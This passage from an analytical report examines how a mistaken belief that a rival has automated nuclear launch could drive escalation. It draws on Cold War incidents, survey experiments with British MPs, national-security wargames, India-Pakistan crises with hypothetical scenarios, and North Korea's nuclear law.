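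The Soviet computer model had a different flaw. It measured how weak the Soviet Union was relative to the United States, which could be much stronger without planning to attack. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes the model's database of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. By 1984 the model put Soviet power at 45 per cent of American power. The programmers considered 60 per cent safe, according to Business Insider, which quotes a declassified US review. The East German spy chief Markus Wolf doubted that the computer project would work as intended.

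In RYAN, a worst-case assumption shaped what intelligence a state collected, but the assumption concerned a deliberate American first strike. Suspecting an automated launch instead would probably make the problem worse, because agents can look for troop movements and evacuations before a planned attack, but a launch caused by a machine fault might follow no visible preparations.

### How close Able Archer came to war

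In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. An *Editorial Note* in the State Department's documentary history of the period reprints much of the evidence, including a letter by Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe. Perroots learned on 5 November that Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany had orders to arm one squadron per regiment and keep it ready to fly within 30 minutes, which could have meant at least 108 aircraft.

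Perroots's commander asked whether to raise the real American alert level. Perroots advised waiting because there was too little evidence. In December he saw a report that another Soviet air army had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote that he did not know what he would have advised if he had seen it at the time. He later learned from Gordievsky's reports that analysts in Moscow expected a Western attack to start from the same stage of readiness that NATO was simulating. To them, a real American alert would have looked like a sign that the attack was coming.

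The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode in 1990, drawing on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. It concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", and it called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". It criticised two US intelligence estimates from 1984 that had dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda, as Odom had dismissed Brezhnev's message. The board admitted it had information the 1984 analysts lacked.

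The board's critics also have good evidence. US intelligence officials who replied to Perroots noted that no other Soviet strategic forces had adopted the same posture. The Defense Intelligence Agency attributed the Soviet measures mainly to instability in the leadership. Gordievsky knew nothing of the air alert and suspected that RYAN might be an internal political ploy. In a 2020 article, "The War Scare That Wasn't", the historian Simon Miles rejected the idea that the exercise nearly led to nuclear war. Jones and colleagues quote a description of the literature as an "echo chamber of inadequate research". The State Department's historians say it is unclear whether Soviet leaders expected an attack.

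The Soviet air alert is well documented, but the claim that war was close depends on what a few men in Moscow were thinking. The alert alone is enough to illustrate the loop between warning systems. Soviet forces saw a NATO exercise and readied real aircraft, and the Americans saw the aircraft and did nothing. This is the best historical example of one side breaking the loop, though Perroots did so without knowing how alarmed the Soviets might be.

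### Petrov's five missiles and the Norwegian rocket

Six weeks before Able Archer, on 26 September 1983, Petrov was at a satellite control centre near Moscow when his console reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Chatham House reconstructs his reasoning, mostly from interviews he gave years later. Data from other satellites matched the warning, and the computer gave it the highest reliability rating. The rating made him more suspicious, because he did not think the system could be so certain under those conditions. Bad weather prevented a visual check, and no radar had confirmed the launch.

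Petrov also thought the attack made no sense, because an American first strike would not come from a single base or consist of five missiles. He knew that the satellites had been rushed into service, and he had spent weeks debugging the main computer. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds that the warning was real at "50/50". Sunlight had triggered the satellites' infrared sensors. It is uncertain how close this came to a launch, since his superiors may have received the warning automatically and would have made their own checks.

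Petrov's estimate happens to match the probability of a real attack after the alarm at the higher prior in the example, and the small size of the apparent attack could have lowered it sharply. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with five missiles, but half of all false alarms would look like that, a 50 per cent chance of a real attack falls to about 2 per cent. But this reasoning assumes that someone planned the attack. If Petrov had believed that an American computer could launch by mistake, seeing only five missiles would have reassured him less, because a malfunction need not follow a war plan. Five would still have seemed odd, since a machine designed to save missiles from destruction would probably fire as many as it could.

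Petrov's case supports keeping a person between the sensors and a launch, if that person knows how the sensors fail and feels free to reject their warnings. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, notes that it is hard to see why a neural network reached its answer, so an officer who relied on one would have trouble recognizing a false alarm the way Petrov did.

The Norwegian rocket incident of January 1995 happened when relations were much friendlier, yet the alarm went higher up the chain of command. Russian radar detected a large research rocket that Norway had launched to study the northern lights, and its early flight looked like that of a missile from an American submarine. Within minutes, the radar track showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that the alarm had led him to use his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

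In 1983 the satellites had reported missiles that did not exist, so a second sensor could have exposed the mistake. The 1995 rocket was real, so another sensor would only have confirmed that it was there, and Russian officers needed to know what it was. Norway had sent notice of the launch weeks in advance, but it had not reached the radar crew. Chatham House takes the incident as evidence that sharing information matters even when relations are good. Yeltsin had little reason to expect an American attack that morning, and no known reason to think that an American machine might launch one by mistake. If he had feared such a mistake, the few minutes he spent waiting for the radar to show whether the rocket was a threat would have been worse.

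## How people in experiments respond to a rival's automation

Neither Petrov nor Yeltsin is known to have thought, when interpreting a warning, that an American machine could launch by itself, so evidence about how people would respond to such a machine has to come from experiments. Researchers have surveyed British voters and members of parliament (MPs) about a Russian nuclear threat that AI would carry out, and have run a wargame in which experienced national security professionals faced a rival whose AI they could not assess. Some of the British respondents backed down, while the wargame players probed their rival and hit it harder.

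### Throwing away the steering wheel

The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons help states get their way except in self-defence, because other nuclear threats are hard to believe. Automated launch might make such threats more believable, much as throwing away the steering wheel helps a driver win a game of chicken. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) trace this comparison to Thomas Schelling's 1966 work.

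Leaders can also make it harder for themselves to back down by making a threat in public, delegating launch authority or putting missiles on high alert. But a person still has to choose to launch, and the target can hope that this person will lose their nerve. Automated launch removes much of that hope, but not all, because leaders still have to build the system and switch it on, and they may keep an override.

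*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes an example Horowitz imagined in 2019. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy could have programmed the American blockade ships to fire on any Soviet vessel that tried to pass. If the Soviet leaders had believed him, they could no longer have hoped he would hold back at the last moment. But Kennedy would have had to trust the system not to mistake an innocent movement for an attempt to break through.

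The possibility of a mistake matters to the target too, because backing down is worthwhile only if it makes the target safer. Let *B* be the value of crossing the rival's red line and *D* the damage from a nuclear launch. Let *p*₁ be the chance of a launch if the target crosses the line, and *p*₀ the chance if it stays back. A target that weighs only these costs and benefits should cross if

*B* > (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*D*

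Automating a launch, like throwing away the steering wheel, raises *p*₁, the chance of a launch if the target crosses the line. An unreliable machine also raises *p*₀, the chance of a launch if the target does not, because it might launch when nobody has crossed the line. If both rise by the same amount, the target has no more reason to back down than before. Schelling's driver does not have this problem, because a car with no steering wheel is unlikely to hit someone who has already left the road.

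### A Russian threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the argument with three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read about a 2030 crisis in which Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

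In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch decision. In the other, he announces that Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on. The system automates launch on warning, but it responds to a conventional attack, so if it works properly, NATO can avoid triggering it by staying out.

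The researchers chose Russia partly because, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, it had not publicly committed to human control of nuclear weapons. They asked respondents how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, whether Britain should join NATO in crossing it, and how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed back.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
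|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Versions each person compared | One | One | Both |
| Effect of automation on the expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Effect on support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
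| Effect on the expected chance of accidental use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In Study 1, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the human-controlled one. But between 42 and 47 per cent, depending on the version they read, still supported using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia. Views did not shift consistently with how hawkish respondents were or how much they said they knew about AI.

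The automated version in Study 1 stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from Study 2 because a real system might have an override. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. The milder wording may have weakened the effect, or Study 1 may have overstated it.

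The MPs read the milder wording too, and their answers are harder to explain. They were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out either one. The share willing to defy it was nine percentage points lower, equivalent to about ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. On the seven-point scale from support to opposition, the average answer moved by only about 0.2 points.

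Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer, and this uncertainty may have made them lean towards avoiding the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down. The survey data cannot show which explanation is right, because MPs gave their best estimate of the risk but not their confidence in it. The second explanation does not require the MPs to have been frightened by the machine.

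MPs who saw both versions may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Schwartz and Horowitz cite work that found little sign of this in similar surveys. It would also be odd for MPs to try to please the researchers on one question but give almost identical answers on the other.

### Why the numbers do not quite fit the argument

In Study 1, automation raised the expected chance of a launch by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line (*p*₁) and by more than 13 points if it stayed out of Estonia (*p*₀), so the expected extra risk from crossing barely changed. The MPs' estimates of both risks hardly moved. The average estimates do not explain why support for crossing the line fell in either group.

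Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident might itself persuade a target to back down. This reasoning holds if backing down ends the crisis and Putin then switches the system off. But if he leaves it on, NATO will have given up Estonia and still face much of the danger. The scenario does not specify which he would do, so respondents may have made different assumptions. Some may simply have disliked the more frightening situation.

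The wording may also have inflated respondents' fear of accidents. Putin's basic threat is about weapons used against his forces, whereas the AI responds to a missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft, so a respondent could reasonably worry that an exercise would trigger it. This broader trigger, rather than the absence of a human decision, may explain part of the difference between the two versions.

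The researchers also tested a vaguer threat that did not explicitly mention using nuclear weapons. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 34 per cent after the vague threat, 38.5 per cent after the explicit human-controlled one and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. Among MPs, making the nuclear threat explicit raised Putin's credibility much more than handing the decision to AI did.

Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest". Their experiments told respondents that the automated system was real, so they could not test how doubt would change the effect. If the effect shrank in proportion to belief, fewer than three MPs in a hundred would change their minds if they thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the system was real. The effect might shrink more slowly if MPs were mainly reacting to uncertainty, which a doubtful claim would increase.

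### A rival with unknown AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an early 2023 wargame about not knowing what a rival's AI can do. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, advised Green, a state whose ally Orange had a maritime dispute with Purple. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability.

The researchers randomly assigned players to two rooms and gave them almost identical briefings. In one room, an intelligence estimate described the extent of Purple's AI capabilities. In the other, players knew that Purple had AI but not how much its leaders and forces relied on it. Purple followed a script that escalated the crisis in each of three rounds, whatever the players did.

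In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The researchers had graded these from 1 to 6 by how much they would escalate the crisis. The average grade did not differ significantly between the rooms, but the mix of grades did. Players who did not know Purple's capabilities made 23 choices at level 3 and 4 at level 1, compared with 14 and 10 in the other room. CSIS interprets the level-3 choices as attempts to test Purple's capabilities and resolve. Players in the other room expected Purple's AI to notice weaker signals.

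The players facing unknown AI also wanted more diplomatic contact, so uncertainty did not only make them aggressive. They recommended sending surveillance forces to find out whether Purple was using AI that might misread Green's intentions. Some worried that Purple would mistake this for a threat and send forces of its own, as in a security dilemma, but the group decided the information was worth the risk.

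The second round began with Purple's missiles hitting an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers. Players then had to choose a military response and which part of Purple's military network to attack. Players who knew about Purple's AI capabilities tended to target the parts that processed data and supported decisions, hoping to slow the crisis down, while those who did not know tended to target the weapons themselves. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that knowing more about a rival's AI may not always lead to safer choices. If Purple had connected its warning data to an automated launch system, attacking its decision network could have been more dangerous than attacking an airfield.

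In the third round, Purple struck targets in both countries, including Green's intelligence satellites and early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Players who knew Purple's capabilities favoured limited strikes that would leave it a way out. The others chose a much stronger conventional response, arguing that they should "escalate to de-escalate". CSIS concludes that they were trying to make up for what they did not know about Purple's AI.

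These players did not rate the nuclear risk significantly higher or lower than players in the other room did. They used more force, apparently without expecting this to make nuclear war more likely, which is how inadvertent escalation can begin. However, the rating scale was crude. Players picked a number from 1, for no risk, through various conventional attacks to 6, for the risk of a large nuclear attack on civilians. Someone who thought a limited nuclear attack was possible but very unlikely had no obvious way to express that.

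CSIS argues that the results contradict the claim that AI triggers a security dilemma and inadvertent escalation, but 29 players are too few to support so strong a conclusion. If the groups were about equal in size, a comparison between them would miss an effect of half a standard deviation, which is usually considered medium-sized, about three times in four. CSIS also acknowledges that trying to reduce uncertainty by testing a rival's capabilities might create a new risk of inadvertent escalation.

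The difference in probing is not strong evidence either. Each room made about 39 choices in the first round. If every choice had been independent, a gap as large as 23 to 14 would occur by chance roughly one time in 20, but each player made three of the choices, so the evidence is weaker than that. The third-round result is more convincing because it was statistically significant, but it needs repeating with more people.

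### Why some backed down and others hit harder

The British respondents knew what the Russian machine would do and that, barring a malfunction, they could avoid triggering it by staying out of Estonia. The CSIS players in the unknown-AI condition, however, did not know what might provoke Purple's systems, and probing was one way to find out.

The two groups also faced different choices. The British respondents were deciding whether their country should enter a war. By the third round of the CSIS game, Purple had already attacked the players' country, and the players had to choose a military response. Backing down would not have helped, because the script made Purple escalate anyway.

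The same government could behave either way. If it were certain that a rival would launch automatically after a particular act, it might avoid that act. If it had only heard rumours of such a system, it might send surveillance aircraft or search the rival's networks to find out whether the rumours were true. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state might keep its claims about automation vague, to create some fear while risking less of its reputation. The CSIS game suggests that this could backfire by giving the rival a reason to probe.

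Uncertainty does not always make people bolder. The cautious players in Schneider and colleagues' 580-player wargame doubted their own weapons, whereas the CSIS players were uncertain about the enemy's system, which they could try to investigate or overpower.

Neither the British surveys nor the CSIS game directly tests a mistaken belief in automated launch. In the surveys, the Russian system is real and respondents know it. In the game, Purple uses AI across its military and government, but players are not told that the AI can launch nuclear weapons.

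The British results are still relevant, because a government that is completely convinced of something false will act as if it were true. If false intelligence persuaded British leaders that Putin had automated his nuclear threat, they might back down as some of the MPs did. But the surveys cannot show how leaders would reach that conclusion from ambiguous evidence, or how Russia would respond if Britain put its forces on alert against a system that did not exist.

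### Newer games with AI

In one wargame, an AI opponent failed to intimidate the human players. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a team representing China confronted two versions of the US National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. The team backed down against a council of people, but when the council was run by AI, the team decided to attack Kinmen and Matsu, two Taiwan-controlled island groups, in preparation for an invasion.

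The institute's explanation is that the human council seemed more willing to act aggressively, while the AI signalled that it would try to minimise confrontation. Handing control to a machine strengthens a threat only if the rival expects the machine to carry it out, and a machine that seems likely to back down may invite a challenge. But this was a single comparison, and Americans played China, so the result is at most a reason not to assume that automation always strengthens a threat.

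The Hoover Institution at Stanford University ran a larger game about an AI-enabled weapon in a crisis between the United States and China. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports the choices of 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president during a confrontation near Taiwan between an American aircraft carrier group and many Chinese maritime militia boats.

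The researchers varied how accurate the American weapon was and how well its crew had been trained. Neither significantly affected the teams' choices. In the second half, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and killed members of the Chinese militia. China then tried either to escalate or to preserve the status quo, and its response did affect the teams' choices.

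This suggests that leaders might pay more attention to a rival's actions than to the technical details of an AI system. If so, visible preparations for war could matter more in a crisis than a suspicion about launch software. But the teams were judging a conventional weapon on their own side, which is very different from fearing that an enemy has automated its nuclear launch.

After the misfire, about 65 per cent of the teams that had begun with a de-escalatory response were aggressive in the second half of the game, as were 94 per cent of those that had started aggressively. Because every team experienced a misfire, the game cannot show how many would have been aggressive without one.

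In autumn 2025, Keating played a later version in which his team advised the Chinese president and had to decide whether to activate an AI system. The system could coordinate the defences of all Chinese ships in the area and had been 95 per cent accurate in tests. Every group in his game kept a human in the loop, even as the crisis became more dangerous, but the script still had the system malfunction and kill Americans.

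The groups' caution supports the view that leaders would be reluctant to give up control, at least when keeping it would not lose them the war within minutes. But an American government that saw a Chinese AI system open fire might still have concluded that China had removed people from the decision, even though every Chinese team had insisted on keeping them involved.

In some simulations, language models play the leaders, as in the border dispute in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026). These simulations measure how models behave, so they don't test how people respond to a rival's automation.

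### How far the results apply to real governments

Results can depend on who takes part. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to trust the algorithm too much or reject it too readily. The experiment concerned advice from one's own AI, but it is a reason not to assume that ordinary voters would react to a rival's AI as generals would.

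The MPs resemble real decision-makers more than the public does, although few are nuclear experts or would take part in a launch decision. Their country's nuclear-armed submarines give it a second-strike capability, so a government that feared losing its missiles in a first strike might see an automated rival very differently.

Most of the evidence is British or American. CSIS wanted more players from outside the United States, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaned towards an American perspective. When Americans play Chinese leaders, they may reproduce American ideas about China. None of these experiments can show how officials in Beijing or Moscow would interpret rumours about American nuclear automation.

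Scripted opponents make it easier to compare groups, because everyone faces the same moves. But a script cannot show each side escalating in response to the other. Purple would have attacked Green's satellites even if every player had stood down. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 wargame with NATO defence attachés that tested AI as an opponent able to generate its own moves. Such an opponent is a possible alternative because it could react to the players' alerts, though its reactions might not resemble a real government's.

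Participants also know that nobody will die. A survey respondent can recommend defending Estonia without facing the consequences, and a player may take risks to see what happens. Others may act more cautiously than they would in a real crisis because their colleagues are watching. The Hoover Institution (2023) asked players to respect the rules of its US-China game "even if facets of the game seem counterintuitive or unrealistic". In a real crisis, a leader who doubted the intelligence could refuse to act on it.

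Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, argues that wargames produce more realistic behaviour than surveys because players compete and face the consequences of their earlier choices. His example is Proud Prophet, a 1983 US wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. It shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Researchers cannot tell from a single game which feature caused the exchange, so Rautenbach recommends simpler games that they can repeat many times while changing one feature, such as whether leaders have AI to advise them.

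A direct test of how a mistaken belief affects escalation would need two live teams, both keeping people in charge of their nuclear weapons. In half of the games, one team would receive ambiguous reports that the other had automated its launch decision. Researchers could see whether that team raised its alert level, how it interpreted a false alarm, and whether the other team raised its own alert level in response. If the reports increased the share of teams that raised their alert level from 20 to 40 per cent, researchers would need about 160 games to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, or around 1,600 players with five on each team.

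## India and Pakistan, the Korean Peninsula and the larger nuclear powers

No experiment has tested how a government would act on a mistaken belief that its rival has automated nuclear launch, so the best guide is the government's own situation. The belief is more dangerous if missiles arrive quickly, warning is poor or the state doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. It is also more dangerous if the same weapons can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, crises are frequent or leaders rarely talk to each other.

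Missile flight time affects both how plausible the belief is and what its consequences are. A president with half an hour's warning can credibly claim to make the launch decision in person. Five minutes is too short for a prime minister to make that claim credibly, so a suspicious neighbour might assume that any launch on warning there would have to be automatic.

### The May 2025 conflict

India and Pakistan share a border, and Global Security Review puts missile flight time between them at "a few minutes". The figure comes from a fictional story about a false alarm, but the distances make it plausible. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026) examines six conflicts and crises between the two countries since their 1998 nuclear tests, about one every four or five years.

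The latest crisis between India and Pakistan began on 22 April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam in Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which called the attack an Indian false-flag operation. In a 25-minute operation early on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups. India then told Pakistan's director of military operations that it had hit no military targets and would stop there unless Pakistan escalated.

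Pakistan said the strikes had killed 31 civilians and that it had shot down five Indian aircraft, which Indian authorities denied. Over the next three nights, both sides attacked with drones and missiles but kept their aircraft in their own airspace. On the night of 9 May, Pakistan claimed to have struck 26 Indian targets. The next morning India fired cruise missiles and other weapons at nine Pakistani military airfields and three air-defence units. A ceasefire took effect that afternoon, 87 hours after the fighting began.

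The closest thing to a nuclear signal was a report that Pakistan was about to convene its National Command Authority, which makes decisions about nuclear weapons. US officials, who had been largely uninvolved, began telephoning both capitals. On 10 May, Pakistan's defence minister said no meeting had taken place. Sood, a former Indian diplomat, concludes that neither government made nuclear threats. Khan (2026), a researcher at a strategic studies institute in Islamabad, calls the conflict the most serious crisis since 1998. Both could be right, since the conventional fighting went further than in earlier crises while the nuclear rhetoric was more restrained.

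The 2019 crisis is a better precedent for a mistaken belief about a rival's nuclear forces. After an air battle in which Pakistan captured an Indian pilot, Pakistan's foreign secretary told Western ambassadors that India had moved a missile unit closer to the border. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, later recalled Indian officials telling him that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack. Pakistan's army chief told another American official that India had deployed its nuclear weapons first. Pompeo wrote that it took "a few hours" to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war.

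Sood suspects some exaggeration, and both governments had a motive to alarm Washington so that it would intervene. But if the fears were real, American diplomats needed hours to dispel them, even though each side thought that people, not an automated system, would make the other's launch decisions.

AI-generated audio was a newer source of confusion during the 2025 fighting. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, describe a recording shared on social media in which a senior Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert. They also say that India and Pakistan have no crisis hotline "worthy of the name". That is too harsh, because the two countries' directors of military operations spoke on the afternoon of the ceasefire, although political leaders had much less contact.

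### Two doctrines and how each side reads them

India has had a policy of no first use since 2003, although it reserves the right to answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. Pakistan has made no such promise. Under what it calls "full spectrum deterrence", it aims to deter conventional as well as nuclear attack, and it keeps its threshold for using nuclear weapons vague. Its arsenal includes the Nasr, a missile with a range of only 70 kilometres.

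Two Pakistani academics, Yasir Hussain and Dalir Khan, doubt the Indian promise. Writing in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, they quote an Indian defence minister's 2019 remark that the policy was "subject to circumstances" and argue that rapid progress in military AI might embolden India to adopt launch on warning. They do not claim that India has done so, or that a machine would make the decision. Sood treats the policy as intact. He thinks India has a clear interest in keeping any conflict non-nuclear because it can deal with most threats using conventional forces.

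Belief that launch is automated would make this disagreement worse. If India launched on a false alarm, it would use nuclear weapons first without meaning to. A promise from Indian leaders would therefore do little to reassure someone who thinks a machine controls the launch.

The two countries also differ in how quickly they could launch. Khan cites an estimate from the Stockholm institute SIPRI that India has deployed about 12 of its 190 warheads. He calculates that India could deploy up to 72 on its existing submarines and Agni-V missiles, and estimates that it could launch in minutes to hours. Pakistan stores its warheads separately from its missiles and would need days to weeks. Khan thinks India's deployment of warheads could lead Pakistan to consider launch on warning.

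In *Understanding Pathways to Nuclear Escalation in Southern Asia*, a collection edited in New Delhi by Sethi (2024), Indian and Pakistani contributors rated the risk of nuclear use through a false alarm as low. Sethi suggests this may be because India, Pakistan and China have not traditionally kept their weapons on hair-trigger alert. That reason is weaker now if Khan is right about India's deployed warheads.

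Sethi also credits all three countries with a "robust" second-strike capability. Khan disagrees about Pakistan, his own country, which has neither a nuclear-powered submarine nor a submarine-launched missile. Sood describes Pakistan's sea-based force as missiles on surface ships, which are much easier to find than submarines. He also calls India's submarine force a work in progress. If Pakistani planners share Khan's doubts, they have more reason than Indian planners to act early in a crisis.

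### AI in the conventional forces

An Indian officer has said that the army used an AI system to find targets in May 2025, with an accuracy of 94 per cent. According to an April 2026 article in South Asian Voices, an online magazine of the Stimson Center, the system combined live data from drones, radars and satellites with 26 years of records on Pakistani units, including their radio emissions and movements. If 94 per cent is the share of targets it identifies correctly, and its errors are independent, a campaign against 50 targets would have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one mistake.

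Rocket launchers, artillery and missile launchers can look alike to sensors, and some Pakistani launchers may carry nuclear weapons. Indian software might therefore mistake a nuclear missile launcher for ordinary artillery. If India attacked it, Pakistan might see the strike as an attempt to destroy its nuclear weapons.

India also uses Akashteer, an automated air-defence network that it credits with stopping Pakistani drones and missiles during the conflict. According to a January 2026 article in South Asian Voices, such networks pass radar data to aircraft and ground units in real time, so they support attack as well as defence. Pakistan's air force has had an AI centre since 2020 that works on electronic warfare, recognising threats and combining data. In February 2026 the air force held an exercise built around AI and networked operations, in which crewed aircraft worked alongside strike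 drones.

None of this automates a nuclear decision. According to *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, a commentary from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, neither country has signalled support for handing that decision to a machine. Still, India's Akashteer network already detects incoming weapons and coordinates the response, and a Pakistani analyst who assumed the worst could easily suspect that India had connected a similar network to its nuclear missiles.

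### Hypothetical 1: Pakistan believes that India has automated

In a hypothetical case set in 2028, India strikes Pakistani airfields after another terrorist attack. Months earlier, Pakistani intelligence had detected a test in which Indian radar data passed automatically to the command that controls India's nuclear missiles. The data went to a display, and a person still had to approve any launch, but Pakistan's planners assume that India has automated launch on warning.

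Pakistan's leaders would first have to decide how to retaliate. In 2025 Pakistan fired conventional Fatah missiles, but radar cannot show what kind of warhead a missile carries. If the leaders believed that an Indian machine might mistake a salvo for a nuclear attack, they could see their usual response as suicidal. They might use drones and artillery instead, or stop fighting. The false belief would then have limited the war, much as the automated Russian threat made some British MPs less willing to fight.

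Pakistan would also worry about having its own warheads ready in time. If it needed two days to fit them to missiles, and the fighting lasted 87 hours as it did in 2025, it would have to start within the first 39 hours to have any missiles ready before the fighting ended. At that point it would not yet know how far India meant to go. Planners who feared a sudden automated launch would probably start on the first day.

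Indian drones and satellites would be looking for convoys of this kind. Because Pakistan has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, Indian officials would probably mistake the convoys for preparations for a nuclear strike, not realizing that Pakistan was protecting itself from an Indian system that did not exist. If India then readied more of its weapons, Pakistan would take this as proof that it had been right.

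A deliberate Pakistani first strike would still make little sense, because an Indian submarine at sea could retaliate even if Pakistan had blinded India's radars. Nuclear use would be more likely to start with an Indian conventional strike on a convoy, perhaps one that targeting software had mistaken for artillery. If the strike made Pakistan's government think it was losing its nuclear weapons, it would feel the "use-it-or-lose-it" pressure that Khan describes.

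India would have strong reason to deny that it had automated any part of its nuclear launch process, and could point out that its published doctrine allows only civilian leaders to authorise a nuclear strike. Pakistani officials who doubt India's no-first-use policy would probably doubt these assurances too.

In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan did not fire back, but there was no crisis at the time. Khan counts the BrahMos among the weapons that blur the line between conventional and nuclear war, and India used it again in May 2025. A stray BrahMos during a war would be much harder to ignore, and anyone who already suspected that computers controlled India's launches would see it as evidence that those computers make mistakes.

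### Hypothetical 2: India believes that Pakistan has automated

In this second invented case, India wrongly concludes that Pakistan has automated launch on warning. This would be hard to believe in peacetime, because a computer cannot launch a stored warhead. It could become believable in a crisis, once India saw Pakistan fitting warheads to missiles. Indian analysts might connect this with the Pakistani air force's work on automated threat recognition. Sood also mentions early assessments that China supplied Pakistan with real-time information during the 2025 fighting. Analysts who recalled them might wonder whether Chinese warning data now fed a Pakistani launch system.

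India's recent policy depends on Pakistani leaders choosing not to answer limited strikes with nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said after the ceasefire that "nuclear blackmail" would not deter India. An automated launch system would remove Pakistani leaders' choice, so an Indian cabinet that believed Pakistan had one might cut its target list or call off the strikes. The cabinet might also dismiss the reports as more blackmail and correctly conclude that the system did not exist.

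Third, and most dangerously, India might keep striking and begin by destroying the radars that it thought supplied data to Pakistan's automated launch system. It attacked air-defence units on the last morning of the 2025 conflict. Pakistan, which in this scenario has kept people in charge of launch decisions, would lose much of its warning just when it most feared for its nuclear forces. Its leaders would have minutes to judge what was coming, under a doctrine that allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

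India would immediately deny a false rumour that it had automated its nuclear launch, because it wants to keep nuclear weapons out of its conflicts with Pakistan. Pakistan relies on Indian uncertainty, so it might leave a similar rumour about itself alone, or even encourage it. India's mistaken belief could therefore last longer than Pakistan's, although it might form more slowly because Indian officials are used to discounting Pakistani nuclear signals. Pakistan's mistaken belief looks more dangerous, because Pakistan has less confidence in its ability to retaliate and would have to begin visible preparations sooner.

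### North Korea's "automatic" strike

North Korea has gone further than any other nuclear state in publicly committing to automatic launch. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* quotes the country's 2022 law, under which "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the nuclear command system, following an "operation plan decided in advance".

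A plan decided in advance may mean standing orders to officers, who would carry it out if they lost contact with Kim Jong Un. "Automatically" would then mean that they had delegated launch authority and needed no further order. The law's trigger is an attack on the command system, not a warning of missiles in flight, and North Korea has no known early-warning satellites to provide such a warning.

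Later changes support this reading. North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026. The government published the full text in November, according to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026). The new Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and says he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state's nuclear command organisation, as translated in *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026).

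The institute considers this the first North Korean mention of nuclear delegation. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) disagrees, arguing that the 2022 law already provided for delegation and that the article probably just publicises existing plans. In both accounts, the authority passes to an organisation of officers.

Someone who read only the press headlines could easily have concluded that North Korea had just automated its arsenal. In May 2026 Fox News described an updated provision for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", words that match the 2022 law but do not appear in Article 89. The text of Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* describes Kim's power to delegate to a military command.

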